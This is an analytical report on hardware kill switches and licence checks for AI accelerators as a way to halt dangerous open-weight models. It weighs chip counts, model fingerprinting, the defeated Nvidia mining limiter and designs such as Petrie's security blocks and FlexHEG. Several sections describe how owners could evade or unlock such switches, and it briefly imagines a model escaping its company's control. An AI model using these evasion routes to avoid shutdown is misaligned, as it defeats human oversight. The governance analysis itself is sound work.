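A running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. A commenter on Hugging Face's *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* says K3 needs about 21 H100s, or a cluster of 16 DGX Sparks. H100 servers usually hold eight chips, so an owner would need three servers. Northflank (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for production use, but a company needs that many to serve a large number of customers, not to run one task for one person.

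### How fast each machine could run

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains 896 smaller networks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each fragment of text. The chips must store all 2.8 trillion parameters but fetch only about 104 billion of them per fragment.

This gives a rough upper limit on speed for a single user, because a chip can't produce a fragment before it has fetched the weights for it. At 4 bits, 104 billion parameters come to 52 GB. Nvidia lists the DGX Spark's memory speed as 273 GB per second. If the desktops take turns, each handling its own layers of the model, then a cluster of them can produce at most

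273 ÷ 52 ≈ 5 fragments per second.

H100s fetch data about twelve times faster, so the same arrangement would allow up to 64 fragments per second. Chips can exceed these limits by sharing the work on each layer, but they must then exchange data constantly, which works better over the fast links inside a server than over cables between desktops. Real speeds are lower than the limits. The H100 and H200 also have to convert K3's 4-bit weights into another format as they run, according to Thunder Compute, another chip-rental company, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can use them directly.

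Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fetches only about 3 billion parameters, or 1.5 GB, to generate each fragment of text. An RTX 4090 can read roughly 1,000 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 670 fragments per second. Even at a fifth of that speed, the model would write faster than anyone could read.

Five fragments per second is slow for a conversation but might be enough for an agent that works unattended. Over a ten-hour night, the agent could produce up to 180,000 fragments, about the length of a long novel.

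### How soon gaming cards catch up

A small model is weaker than a large one released at the same time, but small models improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips, found that a top gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that performed as well as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 51 on an index of general ability in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models when it was released in December 2024, had scored 52.

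Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. The estimate is also more than a year old. If it still holds, a gaming card in December 2026 can run a model roughly as capable as the best models were at some point between December 2025 and June 2026.

On 1 December, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka found had reached the score of Claude Fable 5, one of the two models Anthropic withdrew in June. Nobody can withdraw Ergo, but for now it needs data-centre hardware. By Epoch AI's estimate, a model of similar ability would fit on a gaming card by mid-2027. However, a similar overall score doesn't guarantee the same dangerous skills. Open-weight models are further behind in hacking, by 6 to 7 months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

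### Data centres that would obey an order

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States.

A government with the legal authority can stop a model in these data centres without needing special chips. Once investigators know whose machines are running the model, that provider can search its records for the customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, along with power draw and network traffic, for billing and fraud detection. The provider can then suspend the account or take back the chips. The paper classes this kind of cut-off as deployable now. If the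 provider can't tell which customer is responsible, it can shut down a larger group of machines or cut the power to a building.

An account suspension can also take effect at once, whereas a chip with Petrie's sample licence could run for almost another week.

The main weakness is that the customer may have a copy of the weights elsewhere. They can open an account with another provider, perhaps in a country with looser rules, or divide the work among several providers so that none sees much of it. Rules that make providers check their customers' identities would help. A 2023 US executive order called for such checks on foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. A hardware licence wouldn't solve the problem by itself either, because the new provider would have valid licences for its own chips.

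A switch would still be useful in a cooperative company's data centre if the company lost control of its systems, for example to an intruder or to the model itself. But staff on site could also disconnect the machines by hand, so the switch would be a backup.

### Accelerators in uncooperative hands

A switch would help most where the owner of a data-centre chip won't obey a shutdown order and the authorities can't easily reach the building. Smuggled chips are the clearest case. Smugglers may have taken 450,000 or more into China in 2024 and 2025. If each had at least 80 GB of memory, together they could hold about 22,500 copies of Kimi K3.

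The rest of this group is harder to count. Companies outside the top five held 29% of computing power at the end of 2025, but they include American AI developers, neoclouds and universities that would obey a court order. According to Bogaart and colleagues, China has received about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, including chips Nvidia sold there legally and chips China made itself.

Whether an owner cooperates also depends on who gives the order. The owner of a data centre in Shanghai might ignore the US government but would be unlikely to ignore the Chinese government. If both governments wanted to stop a model, the Chinese authorities could use orders and power cuts just as the American authorities could. The switch matters most when the local government is unwilling to act or doesn't know where the chips are.

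A hardware kill switch would work only on chips sold with one. Accelerators that smugglers have already moved have no licence check, and their owners have no reason to add one.

### Machines that would have no switch

None of the licensing proposals described so far covers gaming cards, laptops or desktop computers. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of desktop graphics cards in a typical year, though many have too little memory for a 35-billion-parameter model. One person could run K3 on 65 gaming cards, but they would need a great deal of power and wiring, so consumer cards are a last resort for the largest models.

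Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme are another gap. A US law could cover Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, but not Huawei. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match a chip's arithmetic speed. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million and Huawei shipped 132,000, about 3% of the total for the five largest makers.

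Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That would still be enough for thousands of copies of a large model, so even a site this much smaller matters for shutting a model down. Huawei's share may also grow, since Beijing has told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips.

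Older accelerators make up the rest. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026) counted about 461,000 chips of the H100's generation and 41,000 of the older A100 in the clusters it tracks. The chips it counted are only a small part of the world's stock, and every accelerator in use today will be an older one without a switch by the time a mandate takes effect.

### How long the old chips would matter

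Supporters of a mandate can point out that the stock of AI chips grows so fast that old ones soon become a small minority. If total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year and nobody retires anything, the share without a switch *t* years after a mandate is

1 ÷ *g*ᵗ.

Estimates of *g* vary. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the total stock would eventually grow at the same rate. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, and Epoch AI gives an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Two years after a mandate, the share without a switch would be 16%, 15% or 9% at these rates, respectively.

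As chips with switches are added, the share without one falls, but the old chips remain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Growth of 2.6 times would bring it to about 39 million by January 2027. If every new chip from that date had a switch, about 39 million H100-equivalents would still lack one. At 20 H100s per copy, they could hold nearly 2 million copies of Kimi K3.

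This figure is rough because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, not memory, but it should be about right for some common chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s and has 192 GB of memory, or 83 GB per H100-equivalent. Nobody would use all the old chips to run one model, but 1% of them would be enough for almost 20,000 copies.

Chips wear out, and owners replace them with more efficient ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people disagree about how many, and that many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Retirement removes little computing power at first because most of it is in new chips. Total computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, so 62% of it is in chips less than a year old.

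The table assumes that each chip works for exactly five years and that growth continues at 2.6 times a year, starting from 39 million H100-equivalents.

| Years after the mandate | Share of computing power without a switch, if nobody retires chips | Old chips still working, with a five-year life | Copies of Kimi K3 the working old chips could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 million |
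| 1 | 38% | 99% | 1.9 million |
| 2 | 15% | 95% | 1.9 million |
| 3 | 6% | 86% | 1.7 million |
| 4 | 2% | 62% | 1.2 million |
| 5 | 1% | 0% | 0 |

The mandate would therefore do little to reduce the number of possible copies for about three years. In practice the decline would be less regular, because a cloud company that would obey a shutdown order may replace its old accelerators and sell them to a buyer who might not. A mandate could address this by requiring large owners to destroy or register the chips they retire.

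A January 2027 start is also unrealistic, since Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate that secure hardware would take at least 18 months to develop. At the current growth rate, the stock of chips without a switch would quadruple in that time.

Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year when raw computing power grew 2.6 times, because newer chips are better suited to the work. At that rate, the old chips' share of that capacity would drop to about 5% in two years. But the old chips can run better models as developers release them. An H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, can load a model that Moonshot published in 2026. The number of copies that fit on the old chips may stay the same while each copy becomes more capable.

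### Whether an update could add a switch to old chips

If Nvidia could add a licence check to chips it has already sold, far fewer chips would need to be replaced. Petrie thought his firmware design might work on some of those already sold.

But secure boot, which the design relies on, doesn't make an owner install new firmware. The H100's current firmware will still be genuine next year. Rollback protection doesn't help either, because the counter blocks old versions only after the owner has installed a newer one, so an owner who never updates can keep using the chip without a licence.

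Nvidia could pressure owners to update by releasing drivers (the software that lets programs use the chip) that work only with the new firmware. Owners who refused would miss bug fixes and might have trouble running new models. K3, for instance, has an unusual design that vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, had to add support for, as Northflank describes. But volunteers could write that kind of support for older drivers too, and a model that already works on a machine doesn't need new software.

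Governments could make the update a condition of getting something chip owners want. Nvidia already requires neoclouds outside the United States to use its location software, and it could similarly require a firmware update. Large cloud companies would probably comply because they depend on Nvidia for support and new chips, but smugglers would not. The update would therefore spread fastest in data centres where a government can already shut down a model by ordering the host to do so.

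### Whether reaching large clusters is enough

A supporter of kill switches could concede that they would miss gaming cards and old chips, but argue that reaching only large clusters would be enough because the worst uses of AI need many copies of a model or very fast ones.

This is plausible for harms that depend on scale. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. An AI system would need a large part of the world's new accelerators to try to overwhelm human institutions with that much labour, and a few thousand gaming cards would not be enough. The same applies to an AI system doing its own research quickly, or a fraud operation holding millions of conversations at once.

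It is less plausible for hacking. Developers often publish the corrected code for a browser's security flaw before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the correction, work out what the flaw was, and attack people who still have the old version. Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do this with Firefox, which has more than 200 million users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes the attacks as "one-click" exploits, so a victim would presumably only have to follow a link.

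That doesn't take a large cluster. GMI Cloud advertises an H100 for $2 an hour, so $1,000 pays for 500 hours on one chip, or about two and a half days on a server with eight. Someone running the model alone would probably use the hardware less efficiently than a company serving many customers, but an ordinary criminal group could afford even ten times the cost. Once the attack existed, the criminals could use it on any number of victims without running the model again. Instructions for a weapon pose the same problem, since one good answer might be enough.

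The result also depends on how a law defines a large cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts that the 2023 US executive order set reporting rules for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the threshold is around 100,000 H100s. A cluster just under that threshold would still have room for almost 5,000 copies of Kimi K3.

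The reply would be stronger if it dropped the cluster threshold and put a switch in every new data-centre accelerator, including those in single servers. That would eventually cover most of the machines that can run the largest open-weight models at a good speed. It wouldn't cover gaming cards, and Epoch AI estimates that smaller models running on those cards match the frontier's abilities 6 to 12 months later. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about three months, so for a model like K3.1 Pro, the switch might make a difference for only three to nine months.

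## Whether a chip can tell which model it is running

Stopping a chip also stops everything else it is doing. A switch would do less damage if the chip could recognise a dangerous model and block only that model. Researchers can often work out which original model a modified copy came from, but they need full access to the copy, and a running chip has much less information than that.

### What the chip sees

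Software that runs a model breaks each layer into multiplications and sends them to the chip. For example, the chip might receive the weights 0.2 and −0.5 and the inputs 3 and 1, and return

0.2 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1.

A data-centre chip does this arithmetic trillions of times a second on large blocks of numbers. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the inputs came from a contract to be translated or from the code of a bank's website, and the weights are the same in both cases.

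Different models also look alike at this level, because the software splits their multiplications into standard-sized pieces. When Ma and Forzani simulated three open-weight models on a chip with a restricted memory system, the main calculations in all three slowed by nearly the same amount.

The general type of work a chip is doing is easier to recognise than the specific model it is running. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine built-in readings, such as power draw and temperature, once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a sensor around the power cables of one H200 and sorted its work into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97%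 accuracy.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on models it had not been trained on, so it must have relied on patterns that many models share. Such patterns help with detecting that a chip is training a model, but not with identifying a particular model. Rahman and Tajdari mention another system, WAVE, that can distinguish some kinds of inference with 87–93% accuracy. It reads detailed counters inside the chip, which makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

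*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that even training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike. It also says that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference through computing power.

### Recognising a modified model

The simplest way to identify a model is to calculate a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of a file. Changing one weight out of 2.8 trillion would leave the model's answers practically the same but change the hash. A list of hashes would therefore catch only exact copies, and would miss a copy that someone had compressed just to fit it on their machine.

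Comparing the weights themselves allows for small changes. A common measure gives 1 if two sets of weights follow the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that this works well after light fine-tuning but breaks down after heavier changes. They developed a method, TrFP, that compares how models process text:

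1. The examiner runs 200 secret test texts through the model.
2. After each layer, the examiner measures how much that layer changed the model's internal numbers, how this differs from the previous layer's change, and how far the numbers have moved in total.
3. The examiner compares these measurements with the original model's. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

| What happened to the model | Similarity of weights | TrFP score (average) |
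|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.51 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruning | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Quantization | Comparison not possible | 0.88 |
| Merging with other models | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Nothing (the two models are unrelated) | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The pruned models' weights looked no more like the original's than unrelated models' weights did. In a test with 56 models, TrFP correctly sorted all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another method traced 76 modified models to the correct one of six families. Merged models were the hardest to place in that test too.

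A chip would struggle to do the same. TrFP needs the model's internal state after every layer, but the chip receives a stream of multiplications. A large model is also split across many chips, so each H100 running Kimi K3 holds only about a twentieth of the model. The test texts have to stay secret, because someone who knows them can train a model to avoid a match, and a secret stored in millions of chips is hard to keep. The largest model in the 56-model test had 14 billion parameters, and K3 has 200 times as many.

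A match would show only which original model the running model was derived from. A hospital's fine-tuned version of K3 and a version without safeguards would both match K3.

### Three ways to decide what to stop

A regulator could stop the whole chip, block a list of dangerous models, or allow only models that an approved party has signed.

| Approach | What the hardware needs | What it stops by mistake | What it means for someone who modifies an open model |
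|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole chip | A licence check, or a way to receive a signed stop message | All the chip's other work | No effect until a shutdown, when all their work stops |
| Block listed models | A way to examine each model, and a signed list that the regulator can update | Harmless relatives of a listed model, and some unrelated models | Their version may stop working if the original goes on the list |
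| Run only signed models | A signature check on every model, and a way to tell models from other data | Every harmless model that nobody has signed | Each new version needs a new signature |

Blocking listed models would not affect most people who modify models, but only if the chip rarely made mistakes. TrFP made no mistakes in 672 comparisons of unrelated models. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.45%, or 450 wrongly blocked models in every 100,000 unrelated ones. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons reused the same 56 models. A chip that examined its owner's models could also expose private work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that poorly designed mechanisms could leak trade secrets and help governments expand surveillance.

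Allowing a chip to run only signed models is technically simpler, because the chip doesn't have to detect disguised variants of a banned model. Changing any weight makes the signature invalid. But a chip processes a model's weights as numbers, just as it does the data in a weather simulation. If it required a signature for every large block of numbers, it would block the simulation too. If it required signatures only for models, an owner could avoid the check by labelling a model as something else.

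The closest thing to an approved list that anyone has tested on a real chip checks the type of work, not the model. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current an H200 drew while idle or running permitted inference, and built a monitor that flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9% of forbidden training samples and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour, which would make the system unusable if each alarm automatically stopped a chip, though an estimate from a single alarm is very rough.

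Kimpson also tested the monitor with an incomplete list. When the list left out recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A list of approved models would likewise cause false alarms for any harmless model that the people who wrote it had forgotten or not yet reviewed.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, and Mithril Security, a startup, have demonstrated a different way to enforce rules on a model's use. The owner lets an untrusted borrower run the model inside secure hardware on the borrower's own machines, without handing over the weights. That can't work for an open-weight model, because the borrower can download the weights and run them outside the secure hardware.

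### A proposal to certify models

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes the third approach, in which a graphics processor would load a model only if the model came with a certificate showing that it met a safety standard. The post compares this certificate to the ones websites use to prove they encrypt visitors' data.

The post acknowledges that the comparison is weak because an authority can check whether a site uses encryption, but nobody knows how to establish that a model is safe. The post therefore suggests certifying that a model is the developer's original version. This assumes that developers generally build in decent safeguards and that the main danger comes from people who remove them. But this certification would also block harmless fine-tuning, and users could still misuse the original.

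As a concession to researchers and hobbyists, the post proposes requiring certificates only for dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger protections. The chip would have to estimate how powerful an uncertified model was. It could use size as a measure, but small models soon become as capable as earlier large ones.

The post proposes putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. One commenter thought it should be in the chip itself, as in Apple's phones, but added that Nvidia's security hardware has probably been tested much less than Apple's. The post's author has built a proof of concept using a security feature of AMD processors, and thinks the harder problem is economic, because Nvidia has little reason to limit which models its customers can run.

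### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has tried to restrict one use of its chips before. In early 2021, people were buying gaming cards in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining meant making huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and a single high-end card could earn about $15 a day. On 18 February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about half. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the limiter responded only to Ethereum's algorithm and similar ones, so miners could still produce currencies that used different algorithms at full speed.

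Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, predicted the same day that Nvidia would easily detect Ethereum mining but have trouble keeping the block in place. They also noted that Nvidia could not restrict cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using old drivers.

Nvidia accidentally broke its own limiter within three weeks of the card's launch by releasing a test driver without the complete limiting code, as Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and it had no expiry date.

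In May 2021, Nvidia extended a revised limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). By August, the mining company NiceHash had software that recovered about 70% of the normal mining speed. The following May, NiceHash announced that it could restore full speed on all but two of the limited card models (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*). Those two had a newer limiter, and NiceHash soon recovered 90% of their speed too (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

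The revised limiter therefore held for about three months and was partly effective for about a year. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limiter about a month later. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a currency similar to Ethereum before and after the change. The card's speed rose from 75 million to 103 million guesses a second, so the limiter had still been reducing mining speed by 27% for anyone without a workaround.

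A limiter for AI models would be harder to build. Every Ethereum miner had to run the same calculation because the network rejected anything else, but people can change a model in many ways without breaking it. Mining and gaming also put very different workloads on a chip, while harmless and harmful uses of a model do not. Finally, halving a miner's speed could make mining unprofitable, but a criminal with a dangerous model might just wait twice as long.

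A similar accidental release could defeat any kind of switch. If Nvidia mistakenly signed firmware without a licence check even once, owners could install it and never update again.

Nvidia has since used a cruder method, a fixed cap on AI speed, to limit a gaming card for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* reports that the card is rated at 2,375 trillion AI operations per second, 29% lower than the standard card's 3,352 trillion. Nvidia locked the AI speed of the card's successor in firmware, but China banned it anyway, according to Jon Peddie Research. A fixed cap doesn't need to recognise a model, but it slows harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

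### The Princeton switch

In his Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Joseph Forzani (2026) designed a small circuit that disables or slows a graphics processor when it receives a 64-byte message from a trusted monitor outside the chip. The monitor, not the chip, would have to work out that a model was dangerous. The circuit checks the message against a secret key, and a counter stops anyone from reusing an old message.

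The circuit would take up less than a millionth of the chip's area. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 0.8 microseconds on a 1.7-gigahertz chip. These figures are good evidence that the switch itself would be small and fast, but they don't include the time the monitor would need to notice a problem and act. Forzani tested the design in RTL, the code engineers use to describe a circuit before making it, on two simple processors called TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In these tests, the circuit accepted genuine messages and rejected reused ones. Forzani didn't test it on a commercial AI chip or with a dangerous model.

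A second Princeton thesis, *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek 2026), proposes slowing a chip by restricting part of its memory. Ma and Forzani later simulated this and three similar throttles on six programs that weren't language models, including scientific and graphics software. Most of these programs slowed far less than the language models did, whereas switching off some of the chip's cores slowed almost everything. A regulator could therefore spare much of a chip's non-AI work without knowing which model was running, but harmless language models would slow along with the dangerous one.

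### What a blunt switch would cost

If a dangerous model uses a share *s* of a fleet's chips, stopping the whole fleet halts

(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

harmless chips for each dangerous one. At a share of 10%, that is 9 harmless chips. At 1%, it is 99.

The share would usually be much smaller. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 H100s, split equally among ten sites, and one customer rents 200 of them. The customer runs a dangerous copy of Kimi K3 on 20 of those chips, which take up most of three eight-chip servers. The last column uses GMI Cloud's price of $2 an hour.

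| What the authorities stop | Chips stopped | Harmless chips stopped for each dangerous one | Rental value of the harmless chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three servers | 24 | 0.2 | $192 |
| The customer's chips | 200 | 9 | $8,640 |
| The site | 10,000 | 499 | $479,040 |
| The whole fleet | 100,000 | 4,999 | $4.8 million |

The damage would exceed the rent, since many customers would lose far more than the price of the chips. Stopping the whole fleet might still be worthwhile to end a large-scale attack, but stopping only the customer's chips would end it at less than a five-hundredth of the cost.

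To stop one site, the authorities have to know where the model is running. To stop only one customer's chips, they also have to know who is running it. Cloud companies could help by asking customers to declare what they use the chips for and comparing the answers with technical data, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests. A false declaration wouldn't identify the model, but investigators could use it to decide which customer to check first. If the authorities couldn't quickly find the customer running the model, they could stop the whole site and restart each customer's chips after checking them.

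A licensing authority would find it hard to target a customer without the cloud company's help. Each licence names a chip, but a cloud company can move a chip from one customer to another in minutes. The authority would need an up-to-date record of who was using which chips, and another customer might be using the chip by the time its licence ran out.

Another option is to slow the connections between chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists such limits alongside kill switches as controls for data centres. Slow links between servers would hamper a model that needed three servers, without affecting work that fits on one. But they would also hamper other large models, and wouldn't affect a version of K3 compressed to fit on a single server.

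Collateral damage matters much less outside shared data centres. If a criminal group owns a server and uses it only for attacks, a switch that stops the whole machine harms nobody else. But if the authorities knew only which country the server was in, they would have to choose between leaving it running and refusing licences to every chip in that country.

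## Whether a switch can survive an owner who has the chip

A criminal group with a private server in its own building can try to remove the kill switch from the chips. Such a server otherwise seems a good target, since stopping it harms nobody else. Most published defences aim to make unlocking thousands of chips too expensive. Shutting down an open-weight model is harder, because someone who unlocked just 20 chips the size of an H100 could run Kimi K3.

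### What an owner can do that a hacker can't

Most computer security protects a machine on its owner's behalf. When hackers break into a bank's computers, the staff can disconnect the affected machine, find the weakness and fix it. A licensing authority can't do that for a chip in someone else's possession. The owner can work on it in private for months, ruin a few chips while learning, and start again. According to the abstract of a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), the usual physical protections have limits against adversaries with unlimited time.

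The security features on Nvidia's H100 help cloud companies keep one customer's data safe from another's. Nvidia didn't design them to resist an owner who has the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports RAND's finding that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites cases in which researchers with physical access broke the protections on chips in current use.

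The defender's main advantage is scale. A smuggler needs a method that works reliably on every chip in a shipment, so the total cost is roughly

cost of developing the method + number of chips × cost of applying it to each.

Suppose a method for unlocking chips costs $10 million to develop and $20,000 per chip to apply. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $210 million, or $21,000 each. Unlocking 20 would cost $10.4 million, or $520,000 each, which would deter most people who only wanted to run a model. But if someone else had developed the method and shared it, unlocking the same 20 chips would cost $400,000. These figures are invented, and Petrie and Aarne say the real cost per chip is difficult to estimate.

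Nobody would pay $20,000 to unlock a new chip if an equally useful old chip without a switch cost less. A stronger lock would therefore matter more to a small group once the old chips wore out.

### Casual users, smugglers and states

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that "tamper-proof" means little without specifying the attacker. It divides attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. The table uses a similar division for two of the designs.

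| Owner | Firmware licence on a current chip | Purpose-built circuits in a new chip |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user or ordinary company | Would probably hold | Would probably hold |
| Smuggling firm or rich criminal group | Might fail on some chips, but harder to defeat on thousands | Should hold against bulk unlocking, but nobody has tested it |
| State | Very unlikely to hold | Uncertain |

Ordinary companies would mostly look for software bugs, and signed firmware can in principle counter that. They also have more to lose than a criminal if caught.

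A smuggling firm could pay for specialists and equipment. Petrie conceded in 2024 that his firmware licence was vulnerable to physical attack, but thought such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

States have laboratories that can take chips apart and study them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best protective enclosures on the market, which are much stronger than anything around an H100. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. A firmware licence on those chips would be unlikely to survive an attack by a state.

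Once one owner defeats a switch, others can reuse the work. After NiceHash defeated Nvidia's mining limiter, ordinary miners could download the result. An exploit that needs only software would spread the same way, but a method that needs a laboratory would stay expensive.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it implausible that even a state would alter thousands of chips one at a time. It worries more about a state planting a weakness during design or manufacture, which every chip would then carry. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design. If 1% of chips had an alteration that the examiners could recognise, a sample of 300 would include at least one with probability

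1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

But if someone had altered only 20 chips in a batch of 100,000, the same sample would have about a 6% chance of including one. Sampling would catch tampering on the scale needed to equip many data centres, but would probably miss the few altered chips needed to run one copy of a large model.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's firmware licence depends on a single check, so an owner only has to defeat that one. His 2025 design replaces it with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. It stops when its allowance runs out and needs its own licence to continue. The licence is the authority's signature on a 128-bit random number that the block has just generated, and the block checks it against a public key built into the circuit.

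The random number stops an owner from using a licence twice. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, using two licences per block per day, would use about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences in five years. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible numbers, so the chance that a new number matches any of the old ones is about 1 in 10²⁵. The blocks also hold no secret to steal, because the key they store is public.

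Petrie argues that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one success. Here, the owner has to get past a very large number of blocks without damaging the chip. If a method worked on each block 99.9% of the time, and its failures were independent, the chance of getting past all 10,000 would be

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

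or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie would place each block's security circuitry right next to the circuitry that does useful work, so that a failed attempt might ruin the chip.

The calculation holds only if the blocks fail independently. Ten thousand copies of the same circuit have the same design flaws, and a flaw in how they check licences could open all of them at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks would use signature methods that should resist quantum computers, and others would use no cryptography. Each block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence would have to contain the 50 bits that the block requests. This design is weaker because every licence reveals part of the secret, but a mathematical breakthrough wouldn't affect it.

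### What the blocks would cost

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this budget tight. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting a small circuit against physical attack takes considerable extra space. But even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, the total would be only 5% of the chip's transistors, a significant but not absurd expense for a manufacturer.

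The effect on speed is unknown. Petrie suggests putting the blocks where signals have time to spare, but gives no measured delay. He also admits that thousands of extra circuits could complicate the chip's layout. He analyses the design on paper and reports no prototype.

His security goal also differs from the one a model shutdown requires. He wants to prevent the unauthorised use of large numbers of chips (10,000 or more), and the main adversary he considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. If such a project spent all its money and unlocked 1,000 chips, the design would have met its goal, even though those chips could still run 50 copies of Kimi K3.

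### FlexHEG's sealed box

Another approach, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would concentrate the protection in one place by sealing an AI chip in an enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, check the chip's work against agreed rules, and block anything that broke them. The idea came from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it, published in 2025.

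The enclosure could be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, like a seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-responsive one has sensors, usually with a battery so they keep working when the power is off. If they detect a break-in, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses. In *flexHEG*, a talk to other AI safety researchers, Davidad accepts that an owner can always crush a machine or slice it open, but says it should then "fail bricked", meaning it should never work again.

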